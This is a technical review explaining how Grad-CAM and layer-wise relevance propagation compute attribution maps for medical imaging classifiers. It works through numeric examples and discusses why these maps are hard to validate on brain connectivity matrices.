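# Grad-CAM and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Medical Imaging, and Their Validation on Connectivity Matrices

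## Clinical image classifiers, attribution maps and connectivity matrices

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining a neural network's output. Given a trained network and one input, such as a chest X-ray, each produces a map that scores the parts of the input by their contribution to the output. Computer scientists developed both for ordinary images, and medical researchers have since applied them to X-rays, brain scans and brain connectivity matrices, which are tables of connection strengths between brain regions.

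A radiologist can check an attribution map of a chest X-ray by seeing whether the highlighted area covers the diseased part of the lung. Nobody can check a map of a connectivity matrix this way, because the matrix is a table of several thousand correlations. Grad-CAM and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation still produce a map for it that looks just as definite.

### Convolutional networks and the class score

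Many clinical image classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The network receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values and passes small filters over it. A filter is a square grid of numbers called weights, often 3 × 3 or 5 × 5. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch of image matches the filter's pattern and low or zero elsewhere, as the medical review *The role of artificial intelligence in the management of liver diseases* explains. The sums, arranged by position, form a new grid called the filter's feature map.

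Further layers apply the same operation to the previous layer's feature maps, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Between layers, the network usually sets negative values to zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, step), and pooling steps shrink each map by keeping one value per small block of cells. The last feature maps keep little of the original resolution. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained such networks on radiographs of 224 × 224 pixels, and the last feature maps had only 7 × 7 cells.

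A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position in the image. Meszlényi, Buza and Vidnyánszky (2017), in *Resting state fMRI functional connectivity-based classification using a convolutional neural network architecture*, calculate that connecting every pixel of a 128 × 128 image to 64 output neurons takes more than a million weights, while 64 filters of 5 × 5 take 1,600. Sharing weights also lets the network recognise a pattern in any part of the image. Both benefits depend on the nature of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and an object remains the same object when it moves.

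The last layers combine the feature maps into one number for each possible answer, the class score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the score is 2 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "no pneumonia", the probability of pneumonia is e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88. Attribution methods usually explain the score rather than the probability, because a class's probability can rise just because another class's score falls.

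Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels of the training images. Nobody writes a rule for identifying pneumonia or can read one from the trained weights. The network that Zech and colleagues used has 6,963,081 parameters.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the class score. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an array with the same dimensions as the input, up to resizing, that can be laid over the input. Grad-CAM computes the scores from the feature maps of a late layer and the gradients of the class score with respect to those maps. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer.

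Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heatmaps as claims, which can be false, about which parts of the input matter to a model's decision. On this view, a bright area over the left lung means that the pixels there raised the model's score for pneumonia, not that the patient has pneumonia there. The paper also points out that such maps rest on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently, though it does not endorse that assumption. If a network gives a high score only when two shadows occur together, dividing the score between them cannot fully describe the computation.

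### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with what a human expert expects. A map can have either property without the other. In the pneumonia example from *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a plausible map highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease.

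A pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from two hospitals could do well by recognizing the hospital if pneumonia is far more common at one of them. In the data that Zech and colleagues collected, 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital is also easy to detect in the image, because radiographers place a metal marker near the edge and the markers differ between sites. Zech and colleagues did not show that their pneumonia classifier relied on the marker. Their maps of the marker came from a separate network trained to identify the hospital.

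If a classifier bases its decision on a marker in the corner of the image, a map that highlights the marker is faithful, though to a radiologist it would look like a failure of the method. A hospital with different markers could learn from that map not to rely on the software. A map that highlighted a shadow in the right lung instead would be plausible but unfaithful, and a radiologist who believed it would wrongly conclude that the classifier had found the shadow. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists image structure, preprocessing and the network's built-in tendencies as reasons why a heatmap may overlap a lesion that played no part in the decision.

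Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. A person who could tell whether an attribution map matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They describe a hypothetical explanation system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model produced its output. Because every map simplifies, there will always be an input on which it fails, so they recommend assessing how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful.

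On chest X-rays, a plausible map is not good evidence that the classifier's answer is correct. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly Grad-CAM maps concentrated on the chest. For their convolutional network, the median concentration was 1.55 to 1.67 times that of an evenly spread map, for both correct and false alarms. At the training hospital, this measure separated correct alarms from false ones no better than chance (AUC 0.484), while the model's own confidence reached 0.646. The measure did better on images from Hanoi (0.618), but still worse than confidence (0.685). Visual inspection by an expert is therefore a weak check on X-rays, though a radiologist would at least notice a bright spot on a metal marker.

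### From a brain scan to a connectivity matrix

Functional connectivity is the correlation between the activity of two brain regions over time. Researchers calculate it from functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which record a blood oxygen signal that follows nerve activity in small cubes of tissue (voxels). Each scan that Meszlényi and colleagues used consists of 120 brain images, one every three seconds. After correcting for head motion and other disturbances, researchers usually proceed as follows.

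1. A parcellation divides the brain into numbered regions. Software first fits each brain to a common template, so that a given number stands for the same structure in everybody.
2. The software averages the signal over all voxels of a region at each time point, which leaves one time series per region.
3. For every pair of regions it computes the Pearson correlation of the two series a and b, r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(bₜ − b̄)²]. The value runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two signals rise and fall together.
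4. The Fisher z-transform, z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], stretches the ends of this scale and brings the distribution of the values closer to a normal one. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.55, and one of 0.9 becomes 1.47.

The entry in row i and column j of the resulting square table is the connection, or edge, between regions i and j. With n regions there are n(n − 1)/2 distinct edges, because the table is symmetric and its diagonal only relates each region to itself. *Connectome-based prediction of future episodic memory performance*, a study of patients with mild cognitive impairment, followed these steps with the 90 cortical and subcortical regions of the Automated Anatomical Labeling (AAL) atlas. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) used the 116-region version of the atlas on the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), a public collection of scans. In *How Reliable Is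 Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the 200-region Schaefer parcellation. Meszlényi and colleagues used an atlas of 499 regions.

| Parcellation | Regions | Cells in the matrix | Distinct edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL, cortical and subcortical | 90 | 8,100 | 4,005 |
| AAL, full | 116 | 13,456 | 6,670 |
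| Schaefer | 200 | 40,000 | 19,900 |
| Willard | 499 | 249,001 | 124,251 |

Studies usually have far fewer people than edges. Meszlényi and colleagues had 146 scans of 49 people for 124,251 edges, and Bhat and colleagues had 875 people for 19,900 edges. Quite different sets of edges can therefore separate patients from controls about equally well, and which set a classifier relies on may depend partly on chance in training. Single edges are also noisy. Bhat and colleagues cite a pooled reliability of about 0.29 for one edge across repeated scans, where 1 would mean perfect repetition.

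A structural connectivity matrix has the same layout as a functional one, but its entries measure connection strength instead of correlation. *A Logic-Based Framework Leveraging Neural Networks* (2019), a study of multiple sclerosis, follows the usual method. It uses an anatomical scan to parcellate the brain into regions and diffusion MRI to trace nerve-fibre tracts, then combines the two to calculate a connection strength for each pair of regions. An entry that counts tracts cannot be negative, and it is zero where the software finds no tract. Two regions can have a high functional correlation without any direct tract between them.

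### How a matrix differs from a photograph

A convolutional network can take either kind of matrix as input, as if it were a grey-scale image. Meszlényi and colleagues compare the matrix entries to pixels, then explain where the comparison does not hold.

The order of the rows in a connectivity matrix is a convention of the atlas. Shuffling the regions, with rows and columns moved together, preserves all the information, whereas shuffling the rows of a photograph ruins it. The order can still influence a network. In *Deep learning and whole-brain networks for biomarker discovery* (2024), a convolutional network that received the regions in anatomical order did slightly better than ten versions trained on random orders. The p-value was 0.09, the lowest possible with only ten shuffles, but the result suggests that networks pick up some of the structure created by the atlas's numbering.

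Adjacent cells in a connectivity matrix can describe unrelated connections. In the AAL numbering, for example, region 42 is the right amygdala and region 43 is the left calcarine cortex, which belongs to the visual system. A filter of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 cells is therefore poorly suited to such a matrix. Meszlényi and colleagues instead used a filter as long as a whole row, which covers all connections of one region at once, followed by a second filter that runs down the column. Bhat and colleagues replaced the matrix with a list of edges as the network's input. Blurring an attribution map, or enlarging it from a coarse grid, does little harm on a photograph, but on a matrix it moves part of one edge's score to edges that merely have nearby numbers.

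Each edge also appears twice, once above the diagonal and once below. The two copies hold the same value, but a network that treats rows and columns differently can give them different scores in the map. A researcher must then average the scores, add them or use only one half of the map, and the choice may change the ranking of the edges.

Finally, experts cannot mark where a disease appears in a connectivity matrix. Some public chest X-ray collections include boxes that radiologists have drawn around each finding. For autism, researchers do not even agree on what such a box should contain. Leming, Górriz and Suckling (2020), in *Ensemble Deep Learning on Large, Mixed-Site fMRI Datasets in Autism*, cite one series of studies that found weaker connectivity in autistic people and another that found stronger connectivity. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* also raises the possibility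 that the difference is spread thinly over the whole brain rather than concentrated at any one connection.

Attribution maps are easier to compare across subjects for connectivity matrices than for X-rays. A given cell of the matrix stands for the same connection in every subject with the same parcellation, whereas a lung lies in a slightly different place on every X-ray. *BrainGB* (2022), a benchmark for neural networks on brain graphs, describes subjects as differing only in their edges. Leming and colleagues used this property to average the maps of many people into one picture of what their models relied on. Averaging removes the scatter between individuals but cannot remove an error that the attribution method makes in the same cells every time.

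### Structural MRI as an intermediate case

Attribution maps are harder to check on structural brain MRI than on X-rays, but easier than on connectivity matrices. MRI shows anatomy, neighbouring voxels belong together, and a neurologist can name any region a map highlights. Often, however, there is no lesion to outline. In Alzheimer's disease, tissue shrinks gradually, with no border between the diseased part and the rest. Knowing which regions the disease affects helps only partly, because Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that a classifier may need only a few of them, for instance in the medial temporal lobe, to reach its best performance. A map that leaves out a damaged region can therefore be entirely faithful to the model. The neurologist can tell whether the highlighted regions make anatomical sense, but not whether the model ignored the others.

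Experts mostly cannot make even this limited judgement about a connectivity matrix, and the field has no settled substitute. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, state that there is no agreed way to validate explanations of trained models in neuroimaging. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* (2025) reported that a literature search with 2,847 hits found no systematic benchmark of attribution methods for functional connectivity. A person could see the pneumonia classifier's shortcut because it was in a corner of the image. In a connectivity matrix, head motion or a difference between scanners can alter the same cells that a disease alters, and the map of a classifier that depends on these motion or scanner effects would look like any other.

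## How Grad-CAM and other gradient methods compute a map

Gradient methods build an attribution map from the derivative of the class score with respect to each input, such as a pixel or an edge. This derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that input alone increases slightly, and the full set of derivatives is the gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient by working through the layers from the output back to the input. A gradient map therefore takes little more computing time than a prediction.

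### Gradient and gradient × input

The plain gradient can serve as a map. For a model with only two edges, a and b, and the class score y = 3a − 2b, the gradient is 3 for a and −2 for b in every person. These numbers measure how sensitive the score is to each edge, but not how much each edge contributed in a particular person. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the input's value. For someone with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the products are 0.3 and −1.2, which add up to the score of −0.9. Edge b contributed more to this person's score, even though the score is more sensitive to edge a.

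The products depend on how the researcher codes the data. An input of zero gets a product of zero, even when the missing connection is the abnormality. Leming and colleagues rescaled their correlations from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so an uncorrelated pair of regions entered their network as 0.5 instead of 0. In the two-edge model, the term 3a becomes 6a′ − 3 on the new scale. An uncorrelated edge a then gets a product of 6 × 0.5 = 3 instead of 0, although each person's score is unchanged.

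Both methods also use only the slope at the input's current value. Suppose the score rises by one point as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so both maps assign this input a value of zero, although setting it to 0 would lower the score by one point.

### Integrated Gradients

*Integrated Gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with level stretches by collecting slopes along a path. The path is a straight line from a reference input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. With f as the class score, the contribution of input i is

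IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example above, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the full rise in the score. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the path. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the exact value.

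In Integrated Gradients, the contributions of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′) (completeness). The method also satisfies two conditions described in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and their predictions differ. Implementation invariance requires the same map for any two networks that always give the same outputs. The original paper claimed that only Integrated Gradients meets its full set of conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples, and gives four other sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients meets within a class of methods.

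None of these conditions determines which reference to use, and on a connectivity matrix the choice can reverse a finding. Suppose the disease score rises as a connection weakens, with a slope of −2. A patient's correlation for that connection is 0.5, and the average for healthy controls is 0.6. With an all-zero reference, the connection's attribution is −2 × 0.5 = −1.0, which counts as evidence against the disease. With the average control as the reference, it is −2 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.2, which counts as evidence for it. Both maps satisfy completeness, but the all-zero reference compares the patient with a brain in which no two regions correlate, and a neurologist would not normally want that comparison.

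### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how derivatives pass back through each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation sets the derivative to zero if the neuron was inactive. Guided backpropagation also does this if the derivative is negative, so only positive derivatives at active neurons continue towards the input. On photographs this produces crisp outlines and textures, but the result is no longer the gradient of the class score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were almost identical. They showed 43 online workers such maps for photographs with two kinds of object and asked which object each map depicted. The workers answered correctly 44.44% of the time. This rose to 61.23% when the researchers multiplied each map by the matching Grad-CAM map, a combination they call Guided Grad-CAM.

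### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores the cells of a late layer's feature maps instead of the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to whole parts of objects and its feature maps still show where those parts are. Grad-CAM computes a map for one image and one class in four steps.

1. Software computes the derivative of the class score y, before the softmax, with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ.
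2. It averages these derivatives over the Z cells of each feature map. The average is the weight of that feature map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. It enlarges L to the size of the input by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells.

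Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, A¹ = [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and A² = [[0, 3], [1, 0]]. If the four derivatives for A¹ are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is their mean, 0.5. Let the weight of A² be −0.25. The weighted maps are [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.0]] and [[0, −0.75], [−0.25, 0]], and their sum is [[0.5, −0.75], [−0.25, 1.0]]. The ReLU step sets the negative values to zero, which leaves [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.0]]. The top right cell had the second-largest magnitude in the sum and counted against the class, but in the finished map it looks the same as a cell that contributed nothing.

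Selvaraju and colleagues applied the ReLU because their networks distinguished many kinds of object, and a negative cell probably belonged to another object in the photograph. Without the ReLU, the error rate in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. However, a classifier that separates patients from controls has only two classes, so evidence against disease is evidence for health, which a doctor may want to see. Reversing the sign of the derivatives recovers this evidence. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map becomes [[0, 0.75], [0.25, 0]].

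The averaging in step 2 also discards information, except in one kind of network. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which requires a network that averages each of its last feature maps into one number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. In such a network, every cell of a feature map has the same derivative, so averaging the derivatives changes nothing. Before the ReLU step, the map divides the score exactly among the cells, apart from constant factors. In other networks, the derivatives can differ between cells of the same feature map. If a feature raises the score on the left side of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its derivatives average to zero and it disappears from the map, even if it strongly affects the score.

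### Layer, class and resolution

A researcher who uses Grad-CAM must choose a layer and a class. Earlier layers have finer feature maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the closer a layer was to the input, the worse its map located objects. They attribute this to the filters in earlier layers, which respond only to small local patterns. Each map is computed from the score for one class, so the maps for "Alzheimer's disease" and "healthy" can highlight different parts of the same scan.

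The method also works in three dimensions, since step 2 can average over a block of cells instead of a square. Song and Yoshida (2024), in *Explainability of three-dimensional convolutional neural networks for functional magnetic resonance imaging*, applied it to 268 fMRI scans of 84 people, 34 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They condensed each scan into three-dimensional maps of brain activity, then trained a 3D version of the image classifier VGG16 on these maps. The heatmaps from their better network, averaged over the patients' test scans, highlighted the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain, and in most cases also the hippocampus.

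The feature maps behind these heatmaps had 14 × 14 × 14 cells. Each scan had 61 × 73 × 61 voxels, so each cell covers about 99 voxels. Interpolation makes the heatmap look smooth but adds no information about which of those 99 voxels mattered. Song and Yoshida acknowledge that the maps locate a region only roughly, although they refer to precise localisation of lesions in their conclusion.

Several variants of Grad-CAM combine the feature maps differently. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the derivatives with a weighted one, and Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern of variation across the feature maps, with no derivative or class score. Song and Yoshida compared five methods of this family and saw little difference between the heatmaps. This agreement is weaker support for the heatmaps than it appears, because their better network ended in the averaging layer that CAM requires, and in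 such a network CAM and Grad-CAM have the same weights up to a constant. The similarity to Eigen-CAM is also a reason for caution. Since Eigen-CAM does not use the class score, the heatmaps may mainly reflect where the feature maps are active, whatever the diagnosis.

Vision transformers need an extra step. A transformer cuts the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the 196 patch tokens can be arranged in a 14 × 14 grid, and each position in the lists serves as one feature map. Many vision transformers compute the class score from one additional token, so the patch tokens of the last layer don't affect the score. The derivatives of the score with respect to those tokens are zero and the map is blank, so researchers use the tokens from before the final attention step. Attention mixes information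 from all the tokens into each one, so a bright cell may reflect a distant part of the image.

### Square filters on a connectivity matrix

Researchers can apply Grad-CAM to a 116 × 116 connectivity matrix. But if an ordinary convolutional network reduces the matrix to 7 × 7 feature maps, each cell covers about 16.6 rows and 16.6 columns, or about 275 entries, and the map cannot single out any one of them. In the AAL atlas, the third row of cells covers roughly regions 34 to 50, which include the hippocampus, the amygdala and much of the visual cortex. A bright cell in that row could come from a connection involved in memory or one involved in vision.

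Enlarging the map also spreads scores to entries that are neighbours only in the atlas numbering. If one cell has the value 1 and the next has 0, interpolation gives an entry halfway between their centres the value 0.5.

The atlas's row order determines which edges share a cell. *Improving the Level of Autism Discrimination through GraphRNN Link Prediction* (2022) points out that this order is only one of many ways to write the same network. A convolutional network trained on a different order would group different edges into each cell, so its Grad-CAM map could differ even for the same brains.

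Averaging the derivatives is also riskier on connectivity matrices than on photographs. A filter that detects fur is useful evidence for "cat" wherever the cat sits, but the position of a value in a matrix determines which connection it describes. A strong correlation may be typical of patients at one position and of controls at another, and a network can learn to treat the two positions in opposite ways. The derivatives for a feature map that detects strong correlations then partly cancel when averaged, and Grad-CAM understates the importance of both connections.

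### Row-and-column filters

Kawahara, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *BrainNetCNN*, designed filters that do not depend on the row order. They worked with 90 × 90 structural connectivity matrices from 168 scans of infants born very preterm, and predicted the children's movement and thinking skills at 18 months. They treat two edges as neighbours if they share a brain region. The neighbours of the entry Aᵢⱼ are therefore the other entries in row i and column j. BrainNetCNN has three kinds of filter:

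- An edge-to-edge filter replaces each entry with a weighted sum over its row and column, Bᵢⱼ = Σₖ (rₖAᵢₖ + cₖAₖⱼ). The output is again a 90 × 90 table.
- An edge-to-node filter reduces each row to one number for that region, aᵢ = Σₖ rₖAᵢₖ.
- A node-to-graph filter combines the regions into a single number, Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ.

Each filter has a separate weight for every region. If the regions are reordered, the network can still compute the same function with its weights reordered to match. No layer merges blocks of adjacent rows, and a Grad-CAM map from an edge-to-edge layer would have one cell per matrix entry without being enlarged. Kawahara and colleagues used the plain gradient instead, computing the derivative of each predicted score with respect to every edge and averaging it over the whole dataset.

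These filters also add their own blur. Leming and Suckling (2020), in *Stochastic encoding of graphs in deep learning allows for complex analysis*, point out that one important edge also raises the scores of other edges in its row or column. This happens because, in a network with a single edge-to-node filter and a single node-to-graph filter, the derivative for the entry Aᵢⱼ is wᵢrⱼ. With three regions, w = (3, 1, 1) and r = (1, 1, 4), the entry in row 1 and column 3 gets 12. The other entries in row 1 get 3, the others in column 3 get 4, and all the rest get 1. The network cannot give one entry a high derivative without raising its whole row or column. Kawahara and colleagues note that several filters together can emphasise distinct edges, but each filter still contributes a pattern of this form. In a Grad-CAM map from an edge-to-edge layer, each cell also combines the 179 entries of its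 row and column.

Graph neural networks also avoid the row-order problem, by keeping a list of features for each region and passing information along the connections. *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis* (2020) computes Grad-CAM at the input layer of such a network to get one score per region. These scores can show which regions are important, but not which connections made them important.

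Grad-CAM is undefined for a plain fully connected network, because there are no feature maps to average over. Kawahara and colleagues built such a network for comparison and gave it the 4,005 distinct edges as a list. Every neuron in its first layer was connected to every edge, so no neuron had a position in the matrix. Treating the input list as the only feature map does not help, because Grad-CAM would multiply all edges by the same average derivative, and after the ReLU step the map would be a rescaled copy of either the positive or the negative correlations. Researchers with such a network need a method that scores the inputs directly, such as gradient × input, *Integrated Gradients* or LRP.

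### Averaging over people and models

The largest early application to functional connectivity is the autism study by Leming and colleagues, which combined 43,838 matrices from 17,614 people in nine collections. The researchers trained 300 networks for each of three tasks: distinguishing autistic people from controls, women from men, and task scans from resting scans. Each network had 24 filters that ran down the columns, followed by 24 that ran along the rows. On autism, the individual networks averaged an AUC of 0.613, and their combined vote reached 0.677.

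Leming and colleagues cite Grad-CAM as their method, but they describe their maps as derivatives of the classifier with respect to the input matrix, with the same dimensions as the input. By that description, the maps are closer to plain gradients than to weighted feature maps. Readers therefore can't determine from the name "Grad-CAM" alone how a connectivity study computed its map.

They averaged the maps, took the highest value for each edge across four frequency bands of the fMRI signal, and plotted the 100 strongest connections. For autism, connections of the right caudate nucleus and the paracentral lobule dominated. Averaging is useful here because, as Leming and Suckling warn, a single network's map may be spurious.

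An average map can also show a pattern that no single case has. Many filters in the autism networks responded most strongly to matrices from one collection, which suggests that the networks processed the collections partly separately. If they used one edge for children in one collection and another edge for adults in a second, the average map would show both edges as moderately important for everybody. Each map also explained whichever class the network predicted, so the average mixes explanations of "autism" with explanations of "control". Because the individual networks were right in only 57% of cases, many of the maps explain a wrong prediction. Leming and colleagues add that the maps do not show whether a highlighted connection is stronger or weaker in autism, or whether it matters by itself or only as part of a larger pattern.

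Averaging also does not remove the blur along rows and columns, because all 300 networks had filters of the same shape. Two regions stand out in the autism map, but the map would look the same whether the blur had spread a few important edges or many connections of those regions really differed.

In their follow-up, Leming and Suckling tried to remove this error by training 300 networks and shuffling the matrix columns differently for each one. The networks learned to tell women from men using 16,970 scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Each filter now covered a random group of edges. An important edge should stand out in every grouping, while the edges that share its filter change from network to network and average out. In the resulting map, the edge between the left and right amygdala had by far the highest value.

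The averaged map still disagreed with a more direct test. Leming and Suckling trained further networks on half of the edges at a time, either including or excluding all 1,105 edges attached to the central executive network, a set of regions active in demanding tasks. The mean AUC was 0.783 with those edges and 0.770 without them, but their Grad-CAM values did not differ significantly from those of the other edges. The researchers suggest that a few very important edges may have gone undetected among more than a thousand ordinary ones, and conclude that the two methods are not interchangeable.

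## How layer-wise relevance propagation computes a map

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the inputs. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, splitting each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it. The resulting map has one value for every pixel or edge. LRP does not require feature maps, so it also works on fully connected networks, for which Grad-CAM is undefined.

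### Passing the score back

LRP began as a constraint rather than a formula. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, called each neuron's share of the class score its relevance and required every layer's relevance to add up to the same total:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = …

Here f(x) is the class score, j runs over the neurons of one layer, and i runs over the neurons of the layer before it. Conservation, the property that the relevance in each layer sums to f(x), does not by itself make a map meaningful. For example, Bach and colleagues describe splitting relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. This preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the score, so evidence against a class looks like evidence for it.

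Their basic rule instead follows what each neuron contributed during the prediction. Neuron i, with activation aᵢ, adds zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. These contributions and a constant called the bias, bⱼ, add up to zⱼ. Neuron i then receives the same proportion of neuron j's relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, feed two hidden neurons without biases. The first neuron adds the inputs, so h₁ = 3. The second subtracts x₂ from x₁, so h₂ = 1. The class score is h₁ + 2h₂ = 5.

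1. The score splits into 3 for h₁ and 2 for h₂.
2. Of the 3 in h₁, x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed 1, so they receive 2 and 1.
3. For h₂, x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed −1, a sum of 1. They receive 2 × 2/1 = 4 and 2 × (−1)/1 = −2.
4. In total, x₁ has a relevance of 6 and x₂ has −1, which add up to the score of 5.

The negative sign is correct, because setting x₂ to zero would raise the score to 6.

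*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) explains that relevance passes back through a ReLU step unchanged. Biases, however, absorb some of it. Bach and colleagues show that a neuron's inputs together receive only the fraction 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ of its relevance. The values in the map therefore don't add up to the class score unless the software spreads the bias's share over the inputs.

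### Noise and negative evidence

The basic rule produces extreme values when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 3 and −2.9, the rule divides each by their sum, 0.1, and passes back 30 and −29. Many such neurons make a map noisy. Other rules limit this effect. In the formulas below, k runs over all inputs of neuron j, a raised plus keeps only positive values, and a raised minus keeps only negative ones.

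- The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a constant ε: Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.
- The gamma rule enlarges positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ: Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ.
- The alpha-beta rule distributes positive and negative contributions separately: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

For the neuron with contributions of 3 and −2.9, assuming that all activations are positive, the rules give these results:

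| Rule | Relevance for the 3 | Relevance for the −2.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 15 | −14.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.94 | −0.94 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon rule keeps the ratio between positive and negative evidence but does not conserve total relevance. It mainly reduces the relevance passed through neurons whose contributions have a small sum, and a very large ε absorbs all relevance. The gamma and alpha-beta rules conserve total relevance in a network without biases, but they change the balance between evidence for and against the class.

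Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes negative evidence, so a map can show an input that lowered the score as having raised it. In the two-input example, h₂ would pass its whole relevance of 2 to x₁. The map would then show 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, although x₂ lowered the score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar objection to Deep Taylor Decomposition, which gives the same maps as this setting in ReLU networks. Deep Taylor Decomposition assumes that the input contains no negative evidence, which the paper found to be untrue of its tasks.

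Researchers have partly chosen the settings by eye. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that α = 2 and β = 1 give "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", which concerns the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model. Bach and colleagues write the same setting as α = 2 and β = −1 because their formula adds the two terms instead of subtracting the second. Using α = 2 and β = 1 in their formula would triple the total relevance at every layer.

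### Different rules at different depths

Practitioners usually combine several rules in one network. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), they use the basic rule in the upper layers, near the output, and the epsilon rule in the middle, because the basic rule gives noisy maps when applied throughout the network. Near the output, relevance has passed through few neurons with cancelling contributions, so the basic rule can keep the negative evidence without adding much noise. Further from the output, each layer can enlarge the extreme values from the layer above, so the map needs more damping.

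Researchers commonly apply the basic rule in the fully connected layers of a convolutional network and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for climate data, reports that other researchers proposed this as best practice. It also describes a version that uses a flat rule in the lowest layers, dividing each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs.

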